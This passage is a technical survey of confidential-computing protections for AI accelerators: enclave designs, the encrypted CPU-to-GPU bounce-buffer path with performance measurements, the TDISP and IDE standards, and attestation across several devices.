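Wang and colleagues classify 51 accelerator enclave designs by where the controller is. In 16, privileged software or firmware on the CPU controls the enclave, so the accelerator can often remain unchanged. In 31, including NVIDIA's, the controller is in the accelerator, on its board or in a separate device next to it. The remaining four split control between the CPU and the accelerator. They include Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, which let a CVM accept a device as trusted and exchange data with it without bounce buffers.

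Wang and colleagues recommend CPU-based control for cloud companies that buy accelerators from other firms, because these companies can update software but cannot redesign the chips. They advise chip makers to build the controls into the accelerator. Few of the designs are easy to reuse on other hardware. Of the 51 designs, 43 support only one type of accelerator, and only 12 have public source code.

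Three research designs change different parts of NVIDIA's arrangement. ITX, the design for Graphcore's IPU, removes the CPU enclave. *TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) encrypts the accelerator's memory and makes the CPU and an NPU protect data in the same units. *CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues) keeps a fault in one accelerator from spreading to others in the same machine.

| Design | CPU enclave | Accelerator's memory | Tested on | Cost compared with no protection |
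|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITX | Not needed | On the chip, in plaintext | Development board with real IPUs | Under 5% loss of performance in training |
| TensorTEE | Needed, with modified hardware | Outside the chip, encrypted | Simulated CPU and NPU | 2.1% overhead in training language models |
| CRONUS | Arm TrustZone | Outside the chip, in plaintext | CPU, NVIDIA GTX 2080 GPU and simulated NPU | Under 7.1% more computing time |

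These percentages do not show which design is fastest, because the researchers ran different workloads on very different hardware.

### Doing without a CPU enclave

On a GPU, software on the CPU controls each step of a job, so the tenant has to trust that software. Vaswani and colleagues could avoid this on Graphcore's IPU because its compiler plans the whole job in advance. The compiler assigns each part of the network to one of the IPU's 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, and schedules every data transfer. The compiled program contains this full plan, so the host has no decisions to make while the job runs.

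Once the tenant has compiled and encrypted the program, a security chip on the IPU's board creates the enclave, exchanges keys with the tenant and starts the job. After that, the host cannot change the IPU's settings or the program's state. The host copies encrypted training data into a buffer in its own memory, and the IPU fetches the data at times set by the program. When the program saves a copy of the weights, it encrypts them and sends them out through a similar buffer.

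Encryption engines on the IPU can handle 32 gigabytes per second, enough to keep up with the PCIe link. The added hardware takes up less than 1% of the chip. Because the memory is on the same chip as the cores, there are no external memory wires to tap. On other processors, cache timing can reveal what a program is doing. The IPU needs no caches because every memory access takes the same time.

Of the three designs, ITX has been tested most convincingly, because Vaswani and colleagues measured training on manufactured chips. They also found that training with ITX was up to 17 times faster than training on a CPU protected by SEV-SNP, though much of that speedup probably comes simply from using an accelerator.

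The main drawback is that an IPU has only about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, while a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Keeping all the weights on chip would require at least 16 IPUs, and the prototype does not encrypt the links between them. The alternative is to fetch weights repeatedly from the host's memory over PCIe, which is much slower than reading them from on-chip memory.

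### Encrypting accelerator memory

Han and colleagues worked on NPUs with GDDR memory, where an attacker could tap the wires between the chips. They assume the attacker can read data, alter it or replace it with an older version. Protecting against all three requires encryption, an integrity check and a record of which version is the latest.

Processors usually protect memory in blocks of 64 bytes and give each block a version number that goes up whenever the block changes. To encrypt a block, the hardware feeds its address and version number into AES with a secret key *K*. This produces a string of random-looking bits, which the hardware combines with the plaintext *P* using XOR, an operation that flips a bit of *P* wherever the string contains a 1:

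*C* = *P* ⊕ AES(*K*, address, version)

Applying the same string again recovers the plaintext. Including the address and version ensures that two blocks, or two versions of one block, never use the same string. As in AES-GCM, the hardware also attaches a tag, which it computes from the encrypted block *C* with a second key:

tag = Hash(*K*′, *C*, address, version)

If someone has altered the block or moved it to another address, the tag will not match when the processor reads the block back. An old block with its old tag will also fail this check, as long as the processor knows the current version number.

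The version numbers take up 7 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, or about 11% extra space, which is too much to fit on the chip. If they are kept in external memory, an attacker can roll them back along with the data. SGX solved this with a Merkle tree. The processor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each group of version numbers, then hashes groups of those hashes until only one is left, which it keeps on the chip. Changing any version number would change that final hash. But each read may require several more reads to check the tree. One gigabyte holds about 16.8 million 64-byte blocks, and a tree that groups them in eights needs eight levels.

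Neural networks can use fewer version numbers because they handle data as tensors, large arrays of numbers that programs usually read or update in full. Separate version numbers for the 65,536 blocks in a 4-megabyte tensor would take up about 459 kilobytes, but if the whole tensor changes together, one is enough. Han and colleagues found that models used only a few hundred tensors in the stage of training they examined, so all the version numbers could fit on the chip and the tree was unnecessary.

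Earlier NPU designs already did this, but CPUs kept protecting memory in small blocks. This mismatch slows jobs that the two processors share. Han and colleagues studied ZeRO-Offload, in which the NPU computes the gradients and the CPU uses them to update the weights. Neither processor could read the other's encrypted memory directly, so the sender had to decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the transfer, and the receiver had to decrypt it and re-encrypt it for its own memory. In a simulated training run of a medium-sized GPT-2, communication rose from 12% of the time without protection to 53% with it. An SGX-style enclave also made the CPU's weight updates up to 3.7 times slower.

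TensorTEE adds CPU hardware that detects when a program is working through a tensor block by block. The hardware then gives the whole tensor a single version number, while other data keeps its ordinary protection. The CPU and the NPU now encrypt tensors the same way, so they can exchange tensors without decrypting them first.

The NPU also keeps one integrity tag for each tensor, which saves memory, but it cannot check the tag until it has read the whole tensor. Waiting would leave its cores idle, so TensorTEE lets the computation start and tracks every result that depends on unchecked data. No such result can leave the NPU's enclave until the check is complete. The NPU could work briefly with altered data, but Han and colleagues argue that an attacker could not use this to steal anything, because the NPU cannot send files elsewhere. The NPU still checks program code before running it.

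In simulation, TensorTEE trained language models 4.0 times as fast as a combination of earlier designs. TensorTEE added only 2.1% to the time of unprotected training, so the combination must have taken about four times as long as unprotected training. On the CPU, the combination used an SGX-style enclave with version numbers and a Merkle tree. A modern CVM uses neither and runs much faster, but it is weaker against physical replay. Most tenants would therefore see a smaller improvement over what they can rent today.

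Wang and colleagues also found a large overhead when the CPU and the accelerator protect memory in different units. In their simulations of language models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights on an NPU, the extra work added 48 to 73% to the time before the first token and about 40 to 45% to the time for the later phase. They doubt that protecting whole tensors would suit GPUs, which access memory in more varied ways, and favour mixing large and small units there. NVIDIA avoids most of this overhead on its HBM-based GPUs by leaving the memory unencrypted, but that is harder to justify for an accelerator with exposed memory chips.

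### Containing faults among several accelerators

A server may hold GPUs, NPUs and other accelerators for several tenants. Many software-based enclave designs run all their drivers inside one trusted operating system. Jiang and colleagues point out that a crash or a security flaw in one driver can then affect every job on the machine. They cite long-term data-centre studies that found about ten times as many faults in servers with accelerators as in CPU-only servers.

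CRONUS gives each accelerator its own small operating system, containing little more than that device's driver and basic memory management. It runs on Arm processors with TrustZone, which divides a machine into a normal side and a protected side. An extension to TrustZone lets CRONUS divide the protected side further, so that one accelerator's software cannot access another's. CRONUS also divides the tenant's program by device. A job that uses a CPU and a GPU has a separate enclave for each, and the tenant does not need to trust the software that runs the NPU.

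The CPU and accelerator enclaves have to call each other constantly. If these calls went through unprotected memory, each would have to be encrypted and answered before the next could begin. CRONUS gives the two enclaves shared memory that outsiders cannot access, so the sender can queue many calls without waiting. The shared memory also prevents the untrusted operating system from reordering or repeating calls.

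The shared memory becomes a security risk if one enclave crashes. An attacker could deliberately crash an enclave, replace it with a malicious one and wait for the other enclave to send it data. CRONUS therefore intercepts any access to memory shared with a failed enclave. It restarts only the affected accelerator's operating system, which takes hundreds of milliseconds, whereas rebooting the whole machine would take minutes.

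Unlike ITX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, CRONUS lets several enclaves use one accelerator at the same time. Jiang and colleagues measured up to 63.4% higher throughput from sharing than from giving the accelerator to a single enclave. Sharing would lower costs for tenants whose jobs are too small to fill a GPU, but it puts different tenants' jobs on the same chip, which makes side channels harder to rule out.

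The tests included training four image-recognition networks on the GPU, but all four are small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about large language models. CRONUS also offers weaker protection than the other two designs against someone inside the data centre. Wang and colleagues list it among the designs that leave data readable in the host's memory, on the PCIe link and in the accelerator's memory.

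### Enclaves from Huawei, AMD and Google

GuardAIn, a design published in 2025, is based on Huawei's Ascend 910A. Like ITX, it needs no CPU enclave. Wang and colleagues report that it puts the encryption engine, root of trust and task scheduler on the NPU. They also propose a scheme, modelled on GuardAIn, for checking the order of a job's steps. If an accelerator checks each command separately, a hostile host could still run a network's unaltered layers in the wrong order. Under the scheme, the tenant encrypts and signs both the steps and their sequence, and the accelerator verifies them together. Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA were the only accelerator makers in the survey with complete attestation.

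AMD has concentrated on connecting devices to its CPU enclaves. SEV-TIO, published in 2023, lets a CVM accept a device directly if the device has matching security hardware. Wang and colleagues say AMD plans to put Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, in future GPUs. The AMD GPUs in the surveyed designs had no attestation. One of those designs, Honeycomb, works around the hardware's limits by analysing each GPU program before it runs and rejecting any that could break the isolation.

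Google's TPUs appear in the survey only as simulations of older models, including TensorTEE's NPU. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside what the company calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves.

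## The encrypted path between CPU and accelerator

A job's CPU and GPU enclaves exchange data, kernels and results in encrypted form through a bounce buffer, an area of memory outside both enclaves. The GPU computes at almost full speed in confidential mode, but copying data to it can be five times slower. Two newer PCIe standards would remove the need for the buffer, but a tenant renting an NVIDIA GPU in late 2026 should still expect to use it.

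### Why a GPU cannot read a CVM's private memory

When a GPU on an ordinary server requests data from CPU memory, a unit in the CPU called the IOMMU checks whether the GPU may read that address. The hypervisor writes the IOMMU's rules. A dishonest provider could therefore give another device access to a tenant's memory, or replace the GPU with a device that records everything it reads.

TDX and SEV-SNP close this gap by limiting every device to the CVM's shared pages, even if the IOMMU's rules allow more. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that this limit also stops a malicious GPU from searching the CVM's private memory.

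Disks and network cards only store or forward the tenant's data, so they never need the key to it. Gu and colleagues point out that a GPU has to compute on plaintext, so it needs both the key and hardware to decrypt what it receives.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a program in the CVM copies 64 megabytes of weights from the CVM's private memory to an H100. The program calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for controlling GPUs, which gets a session key from the GPU driver. Eight copy engines on the H100 can handle encrypted transfers. Each has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for drivers. These make up 32 of the 44 keys that Gu and colleagues listed.

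CUDA encrypts the weights in pieces on the CPU with AES-GCM, using the OpenSSL library, and places each encrypted piece in the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid counted calls to OpenSSL's decryption function while a B200 sent 8.25 gibibytes back to its CVM. They recorded 17,505 calls of about 517 kilobytes each, the same size as the driver's bounce buffers. At that size, 64 megabytes of weights would need about 130 pieces. Linux has its own bounce buffers for a CVM's disk and network traffic, but the GPU transfers did not use them.

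A copy engine on the GPU then fetches each piece over PCIe by direct memory access. A bus analyser on the link would record only encrypted data and tags. The copy engine recomputes the tag and, if it matches, writes the decrypted weights to the GPU's protected memory. If anyone has altered the piece, the tags differ and the transfer fails with an error. When the copy finishes, the GPU sends an encrypted signal back through shared memory.

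AES-GCM also needs a different number for every message, called an initialization vector (IV). If two messages *P*₁ and *P*₂ had the same key and the same IV, the cipher would combine both with the same string of bits. An attacker could then cancel out that string by combining the encrypted messages *C*₁ and *C*₂:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

Encrypting two messages with the same key and initialization vector (IV) would reveal every position where the plaintexts differ. NVIDIA uses a 96-bit counter as the IV and increments it after each message. The receiver uses its own counter instead of a number sent by the other side, so if an attacker resends a recorded message, the counter has already advanced and the tag no longer matches. NVIDIA's software can replace the key before the counter runs out.

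Results return to the CVM by the same route in reverse. Some programs let NVIDIA's driver move data between CPU and GPU memory automatically, and in confidential mode those transfers go through bounce buffers too.

Gu and colleagues inferred part of this sequence by intercepting CUDA's calls to OpenSSL and matching the keys it used to particular parts of the GPU. Asad and Grunseid's count of OpenSSL calls supports this inference.

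### Submitting a kernel

To run a kernel, the GPU needs the kernel's code, its arguments (such as the address of the weights) and a launch configuration that divides the work among the cores. The CPU sends the code in advance, like any other large piece of data. The arguments and configuration are small, but the CPU has to send them for each launch. Without protection, the CPU writes its commands into memory that the GPU can read, adds their location to a queue and signals the GPU to start. A hostile host could read or change any of this.

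Gu and colleagues traced a protected version of the process in NVIDIA's open-source memory-management driver. This driver submits jobs such as copying pages, not the tenant's kernels. At start-up, it sends signed commands to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 launch channels, whose queues are in protected GPU memory. Neither the host nor the driver can reach these queues, so the GPU has to fetch its own instructions.

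To submit a job, the driver encrypts the job's commands and a short launcher, then places both in the bounce buffer. Each launch channel begins with a fixed command that decrypts the launcher into protected memory. The launcher decrypts the job's commands and starts them on a copy engine. A companion channel then returns the launch channel to its starting point, and the driver watches for an encrypted signal that the job is done.

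Published accounts disagree about the route a tenant's kernels take. Asad and Grunseid say each submission is an encrypted call to the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with NVIDIA's driver in the operating system, while CUDA appears to launch kernels without going through that driver. They speculate that SEC2 handles the launches. The disagreement affects the explanation for the delay in launching a kernel, but not the measured length of that delay.

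The unencrypted information on the GSP's channel includes markers showing which command to read or write next. Gu and colleagues warn that a host could repeat, drop or reorder calls by changing these markers, although it could not forge a command. SEC2's queue exposes similar markers, but its signature checks should stop altered commands from running. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the markers.

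### How fast data crosses

The most detailed public measurements on Blackwell GPUs come from people with a commercial interest in the technology. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, both confidential AI companies. Their papers still report large slowdowns as well as fixes.

Yin and Wang tested one B300 in a server with two Intel Xeon 6787P processors, with confidential mode on and off. They had the server for a limited time, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

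| Test on a B300 | Protection off | Protection on | On ÷ off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, trillion operations per second | 1,573.7 | 1,569.8 | 0.998 |
| GPU memory access, GB/s | 3,156 | 2,879 | 0.912 |
| CPU to GPU, one context, GB/s | 55.5 | 11.3 | 0.203 |
| GPU to CPU, one context, GB/s | 57.4 | 12.1 | 0.211 |
| CPU to GPU, best result with several processes, GB/s | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.615 |
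| GPU to CPU, best result with several processes, GB/s | 57.4 | 40.0 | 0.697 |

Protection barely affected the GPU's calculations. In a longer test, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took 0.12% more time with protection on. The 9% drop in the memory test is harder to explain, since NVIDIA does not appear to encrypt this memory. Whatever caused the drop did not noticeably slow the chain, which used 6.4 gigabytes of weights stored on the GPU.

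Transfers to and from the CPU ran at about a fifth of their normal speed. Transfers on an H200, from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, slowed similarly, from 55.3 to 10.0 GB/s.

Programmers usually speed up transfers by running several at once. A CUDA program opens a context, which is its session with the GPU, and can divide its work within that context into queues called streams. Yin and Wang tested a server with RTX PRO 6000 cards and found that, with protection on, speed stayed at about 5 GB/s when they added streams to one context. Adding contexts raised the combined speed, which reached about 35 GB/s with 24 contexts. A different test program reached about 11.5 GB/s with a single context on the same cards, so the trend is more reliable than the exact starting speed.

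Spreading 32-byte copies from GPU to CPU over sixteen streams cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds with protection off, but left it at about 40 with protection on. PyTorch can normally request a copy and continue with other work before the copy finishes. In confidential mode it still accepts such requests, but the CPU thread has to wait for the whole transfer, which can noticeably slow a program serving a language model.

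Yin and Wang measured 5.2 seconds to create contexts for eight workers and 3.9 seconds to close them, so a program benefits from the extra contexts only if it keeps them open and reuses them.

Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of transfers of different sizes on a B200, in a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors. The times in the table below are calculated from those speeds.

| Transfer size | Speed with protection on | Time per transfer | CPU use by encryption code, share of one core |
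|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | about 32 µs | 8.7% |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | about 35 µs | 9.0% |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | about 53 µs | 28.2% |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | about 145 µs | 49.6% |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | about 1.8 ms | 75.1% |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | about 7.0 ms | 76.9% |

A 64-kilobyte transfer takes hardly longer than a 4-kilobyte one, so a program that sends many small pieces wastes most of the link's capacity. The top speed of roughly 10 GB/s is close to Yin and Wang's result for a single context. However, elsewhere in their paper Asad and Grunseid report a CPU-to-GPU speed of only 3.5 GB/s, against 51.6 GB/s without protection, and do not explain why the two protected speeds differ.

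### The cost of a kernel submission

Asad and Grunseid timed kernel submissions with a small CUDA program that used neither PyTorch nor any serving software. One submission took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds either way, so the extra time came from sending the command. When they repeated the test on a CVM with eight GPUs, each submission took about 31 microseconds.

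They then imitated one step of a language model producing text, with about 181 kernel launches. Submitting the kernels separately took 2,644 microseconds with protection off and 6,358 with it on. They repeated the same GPU calculations using a CUDA graph, which records a series of kernels so that the CPU can submit them all together. This removed almost all the extra time, with the step taking 2,500 microseconds with protection off and 2,589 with it on.

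Asad and Grunseid estimate the delay by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds, a figure they advise treating as a minimum. For 181 launches, that gives about 2,170 microseconds, but the measured increase was 3,714 microseconds, or about 20 per launch. The formula explains why graphs help, but it can badly underestimate the delay for a particular program.

Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's usual timers could return negative durations in confidential mode, so they used the GPU's global clock or measured total elapsed time. They describe the problem as an intentional restriction to prevent timing attacks. In its release notes for a later driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, NVIDIA instead attributes the problem to the order in which signals arrive and adds a workaround for "bounce-buffer CC modes". At least part of the problem therefore seems to have been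 a bug.

### Why the setup figures differ

The two papers give setup costs of 3 to 6 microseconds, 12 microseconds and 330 microseconds. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 µs | Preparing the cipher for one small transfer | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |
| About 12 µs | Extra time to submit one kernel | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |
| About 32 µs | One complete 4-kilobyte transfer | Calculated from Asad and Grunseid's speeds, B200 |
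| About 40 µs | One complete 32-byte copy from GPU to CPU | Yin and Wang |
| About 330 µs | Estimated setup for one copy from CPU to GPU | Yin and Wang |

The times reported for complete small transfers agree fairly well, and preparing the cipher accounts for only a small part of each. The exception is the 330 microseconds, which Yin and Wang inferred from timings inside the CVM without tracing the driver or the copy engines. They describe it as a fixed delay on every crossing, but their own 32-byte copies took only about 40 microseconds in total.

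Yin and Wang's profile of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, suggests that only certain copies are this slow. With protection on, the average time for copies that reserved new memory each time rose from 32 microseconds to 1,389, while the average for copies into already reserved memory rose only from 25 to 31. Reserving memory may not be the cause, because vLLM ran no faster after Yin and Wang patched it to reuse the same memory. The source of the delay is still unclear, so 330 microseconds should not be added to every transfer.

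### Is encryption itself the bottleneck?

Yin and Wang tested how the CPU's encryption affects transfer speed by turning off some of its encryption instructions. Without the basic ones, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirmed that the CPU's encryption has an effect. With the basic instructions on and only the newer ones that process several blocks at once disabled, speed fell by 3.4%. If the CPU had already been encrypting as fast as it could, losing the newer instructions should have reduced speed much more.

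Encryption matters more for large transfers in a single context. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption kept one CPU core about 77% busy, and that one core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. Adding threads did not increase the transfer speed from CPU to GPU, which was 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads and fell to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

Asad and Grunseid conclude that only about one core encrypts at a time for each GPU, and that the way to get more speed is to use more GPUs. But they tested only one context. Yin and Wang's B300 reached 34 GB/s with several processes, more than twice what Asad and Grunseid measured for one core. The processors were different models, but a gap this large suggests that several cores were encrypting at once for the same GPU. The one-core limit is therefore more likely to apply to each context than to each GPU.

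Yin and Wang attribute the limit to the GPU's secure copy channels. They cite an NVIDIA operations guide, according to which confidential mode caps the number of contexts because these channels are in short supply. A faster cipher would therefore speed up large copies somewhat and small ones hardly at all. Avoiding the bounce buffer should speed up both.

### The standards meant to remove the detour

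Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves PCIe encryption from software on the CPU cores into hardware. The CPU's PCIe port and the device encrypt and check the traffic between them. This protects against a bus analyser, but with IDE alone the CPU would still block the device from a CVM's private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets the CVM verify the device and grant it access.

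Intel's version of this system is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both rely on a trusted manager that the hypervisor does not control. Intel's manager is software running in a protected mode of the CPU, while AMD's is firmware on a separate security processor. Gu and colleagues describe how the manager authenticates the device and collects signed evidence of its firmware. The device locks its configuration, and the CVM examines the evidence before deciding whether to accept the device. If the CVM accepts it, the IOMMU lets the device read and write private memory. A marker called the T-bit on each PCIe packet identifies traffic from the trusted device.

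The host has to ask the trusted manager to install the keys, even when only link encryption is needed. According to a note on the Linux code that Torvalds merged, this is because a CVM may later ask the manager to vouch for the device, and the CVM could not rely on keys chosen by a host it does not trust.

Direct access would remove the software encryption and the extra copying, but the tenant would have to trust the device more. With TDISP, a compromised GPU could reach any private memory that the CVM had opened to it, not just the shared pages.

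The CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must let IDE traffic pass through. Both ends also need software support.

### What is available in late 2026

The hardware arrived before the software. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect and that NVIDIA plans to support the same approach on Blackwell, but Intel did not expect operating-system support until later in 2025. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present direct access as an option for Blackwell GPUs but also describe it as a future feature. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* from the same month list only bounce buffers for its single-GPU modes.

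Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed code for AMD's SEV-TIO that lets a CVM lock and accept a device. This is the second of four planned phases, after link encryption and before direct memory access and full device attestation. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed code for Intel's processors that handles only link encryption, which has to be in place before a CVM can accept a device.

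According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supported only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid used a later version, 595.71.05, and wrote in June 2026 that the support TDISP needs was "not yet shipping on this stack".

The clearest recent progress involves Azure Boost, Microsoft's hardware for cloud storage and networking, rather than a GPU. *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reports what Microsoft calls the first industry demonstration of TDISP with Azure Boost. Microsoft showed it on 18 November 2026 at up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. That is close to the speed of an unprotected GPU link in Yin and Wang's tests, but the demonstration does not show that a confidential GPU can match it.

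Intel is still developing its design, and by September 2026 its list of TDX documents included a specification for a "simplified" TDX Connect. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that the company also plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX with trusted device connections.

Google's first confidential TPU, the 8tx, also depends on another company's CPU enclave. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (November 2026) reports that Google pairs the chip with AMD processors, probably because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86 chips.

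A tenant choosing a GPU service should ask the provider whether the GPU can access private memory directly. Neither CPU support alone nor an encrypted PCIe link is enough for this.

### Intel's Data Streaming Accelerator

Intel's Data Streaming Accelerator can copy data without occupying a CPU core, but it does not perform AES-GCM encryption, so it could not replace the slow step in using bounce buffers. It could only copy data that is already encrypted from one shared area to another. Software sees it as a PCIe device, even though it is part of the CPU chip, so the same default rule should keep it out of a CVM's private memory. TDX Connect could in principle let a CVM accept it as a trusted device. Neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid tested it, so their measurements don't show how much time it might save.

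## Attestation and the release of keys across devices

Before a tenant sends a rented machine the key to its weights or data, the tenant needs evidence that the CVM and the accelerator are genuine, run approved software and are connected to each other. Attestation works well for checking one device, but proving that several devices are connected to each other is harder. On servers that connect GPUs through switches, part of that evidence is still missing.

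### One CVM and one GPU

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a company runs its model on someone else's servers. The company builds and signs the image the CVM will start from, and encrypts the weights. It stores the decryption key in a key-management system, with a policy stating which hardware and software may receive it. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode and launches the CVM from the company's image.

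The CPU measures the CVM as it starts, which means that it computes hashes of what it loads. Intel's TDX hashes the CVM's initial memory contents, and later stages of the start-up add the operating system and its settings to a set of registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so a provider who substituted an altered operating system could not restore the expected value afterwards. But the registers only cover what the start-up software measures, so they might not reflect a program that the CVM downloads later.

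Next, the verifier (the program or service that checks the evidence) sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The CVM then requests a signed report from the CPU. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, lists what a TDX report contains. Besides the measurements, the report gives the security versions of Intel's components and shows whether the CVM is in debug mode, which would let the hypervisor read its private memory. It also has 64 bytes that the CVM can fill with data of its choice, such as a hash of the nonce and of a public key it has just created.

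AMD's SEV-SNP produces a similar report, which firmware on a separate security processor signs with a key specific to the chip. Tenants should check who signs the report they receive. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, some reports come from dedicated hardware and others from a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that records how a computer starts up. With a virtual TPM, the tenant has to trust that software too.

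The GPU driver in the CVM then passes a nonce to the GPU, which returns signed measurements and a certificate chain back to NVIDIA's root. The verifier checks the signatures and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. This query can include its own nonce, so the host cannot replay an old "good" result. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with expected values from several sources.

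| What the verifier checks | Where the expected value comes from |
|---|---|
| The CVM's image, including the GPU driver | The tenant, who registers it before launch |
| The CPU's firmware and enclave software | Intel or AMD |
| The GPU's firmware | NVIDIA's list of signed "golden" measurements |
| The nonces | The verifier |

If everything matches, a program called a key broker releases the key. It can encrypt the key with the public key from the CPU's report, so that only this CVM can decrypt it. Without this encryption, the host could forward a genuine report and collect the key. The CVM then decrypts the weights in its private memory and starts accepting requests.

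NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists tests for operators to run before relying on such a system. They include changing the image of the confidential virtual machine (CVM), turning off the GPU's confidential mode, letting the revocation data expire and trying to open a session inside the running CVM. In each case the system must "fail closed", meaning that it refuses by default.

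### Why two valid reports are not enough

A provider could attach a tampered device to the tenant's CVM while keeping a genuine H100 in another server. It could then forward the nonce to the H100 and return the H100's report. The CPU and GPU reports would both be valid and recent, but the tenant's data would go to the tampered device.

The CVM can rule this out using its encrypted session with the GPU. While setting up the session, the GPU signs part of the key exchange with a key that its certificates cover. If the same GPU also signed the attestation report, the CVM can confirm that the report came from the device at the other end of the session. The CVM can also include a hash of the GPU's report in its 64 bytes, so that the CPU's signature covers both reports. These checks depend on software inside the CVM, so the tenant has to verify the CPU's report before trusting what the CVM reports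 about the GPU.

Commercial services now combine CPU and GPU attestation results. Intel (2026) describes a service that accepts evidence from a CVM and up to eight GPUs in one request. Intel checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA and returns one signed token, a short file containing both sets of results. The token does not by itself prove that the devices are connected, because Intel's description allows the GPU to be in a different server from the CVM.

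The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a field for recording whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", which can be true, false or unknown. Tenants are supposed to release secrets only if every component is both trusted and bound to the rest. However, the field is optional, and the draft does not specify how to prove the binding. A cautious tenant would treat a missing or unknown value as a failure.

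The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check. If the provider could attach another GPU to a running CVM, the token would no longer describe the machine, so the system has to block such changes or repeat the whole attestation.

### Checking a job against its manifest

This is harder in mixed data centres because many accelerators cannot produce an attestation report. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 accelerators in the enclave designs they surveyed had no attestation.

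In Dhar and colleagues' design, the tenant writes down the approved configuration in advance, in a manifest that specifies the job's hardware and the code for each device. In their example, the tenant requests a CPU and an NPU that can create enclaves and a solid-state drive (SSD) that cannot. A security controller, the trusted device that guards hardware without enclaves, gathers the attestation evidence.

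| Resource | Amount requested | Evidence | What should make verification fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 4 cores, 64 GB of memory | Report signed by the CPU | Wrong code or size; outdated firmware |
| NPU | 8 cores, 32 GB of memory | Report signed by the NPU | Wrong code or configuration; outdated firmware |
| SSD | 2 TB | Report from the security controller | Wrong drive; no proof that its enclosure is intact |

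The provider's management software picks the physical devices. The controller confirms that no other job is using the SSD and cuts the drive's power to reset it to factory settings. It then collects the signed reports from the CPU and the NPU, and adds a report on its own firmware and proof from a sensor chip that monitors the enclosure for tampering. The combined report goes to the tenant's verifier.

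The verifier checks the controller's report first, because a fake controller could report an SSD that does not exist, even though it could not forge the CPU's or the NPU's signature. The verifier then checks each device's report and compares the full set with the manifest. If the provider supplied an NPU with four cores instead of the eight specified in the manifest, the job should fail even if the NPU's report is genuine.

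Once everything matches, the verifier and the controller agree on a secret key for the job. The controller passes it to the CPU and NPU enclaves, which use it to encrypt the traffic between devices. From then on, the management software cannot change the job's configuration, and a tenant who wants another GPU must repeat attestation.

The evidence for the SSD is the weakest because the drive signs nothing. If someone had altered its stored firmware before installation, cutting the power might simply reload the altered version. There is also some doubt about the other devices, because Dhar and colleagues ran their attestation test with software TPMs. The test collected about 245 kilobytes of signed start-up records, but it covered only the exchange of messages and not the hardware signatures a real system would need.

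### The switches between GPUs

The same problem arises in commercial servers with eight GPUs. In the B300 machine that Yin and Wang tested, the GPUs communicate over NVLink through two switch chips. The provider runs a program called Fabric Manager, which divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Before a tenant's CVM starts, Fabric Manager sets up the switches' routing tables, which determine where each GPU's traffic can go.

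The tenant can see its NVLink connections from inside the CVM, but neither that view nor the CPU's and GPUs' reports show which copy of Fabric Manager the provider is running, how it is configured or what the routing tables contain. The provider could change any of these, and the tenant's checks would still pass as long as the visible connections looked normal.

The damage this could do is uncertain. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, so another tenant's GPU should not be able to read misrouted data, as long as the GPUs share their keys only within the tenant's own group. A dishonest provider might still learn something from the pattern of traffic, or disrupt the job. Yin and Wang ran two tenants at once with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own pair. This is good evidence that the groups work when the provider sets them up correctly, but they did not test a hostile provider.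 Mistakes are also possible. A bug left Fabric Manager with outdated records, which prevented Yin and Wang from completing their eight-GPU tests.

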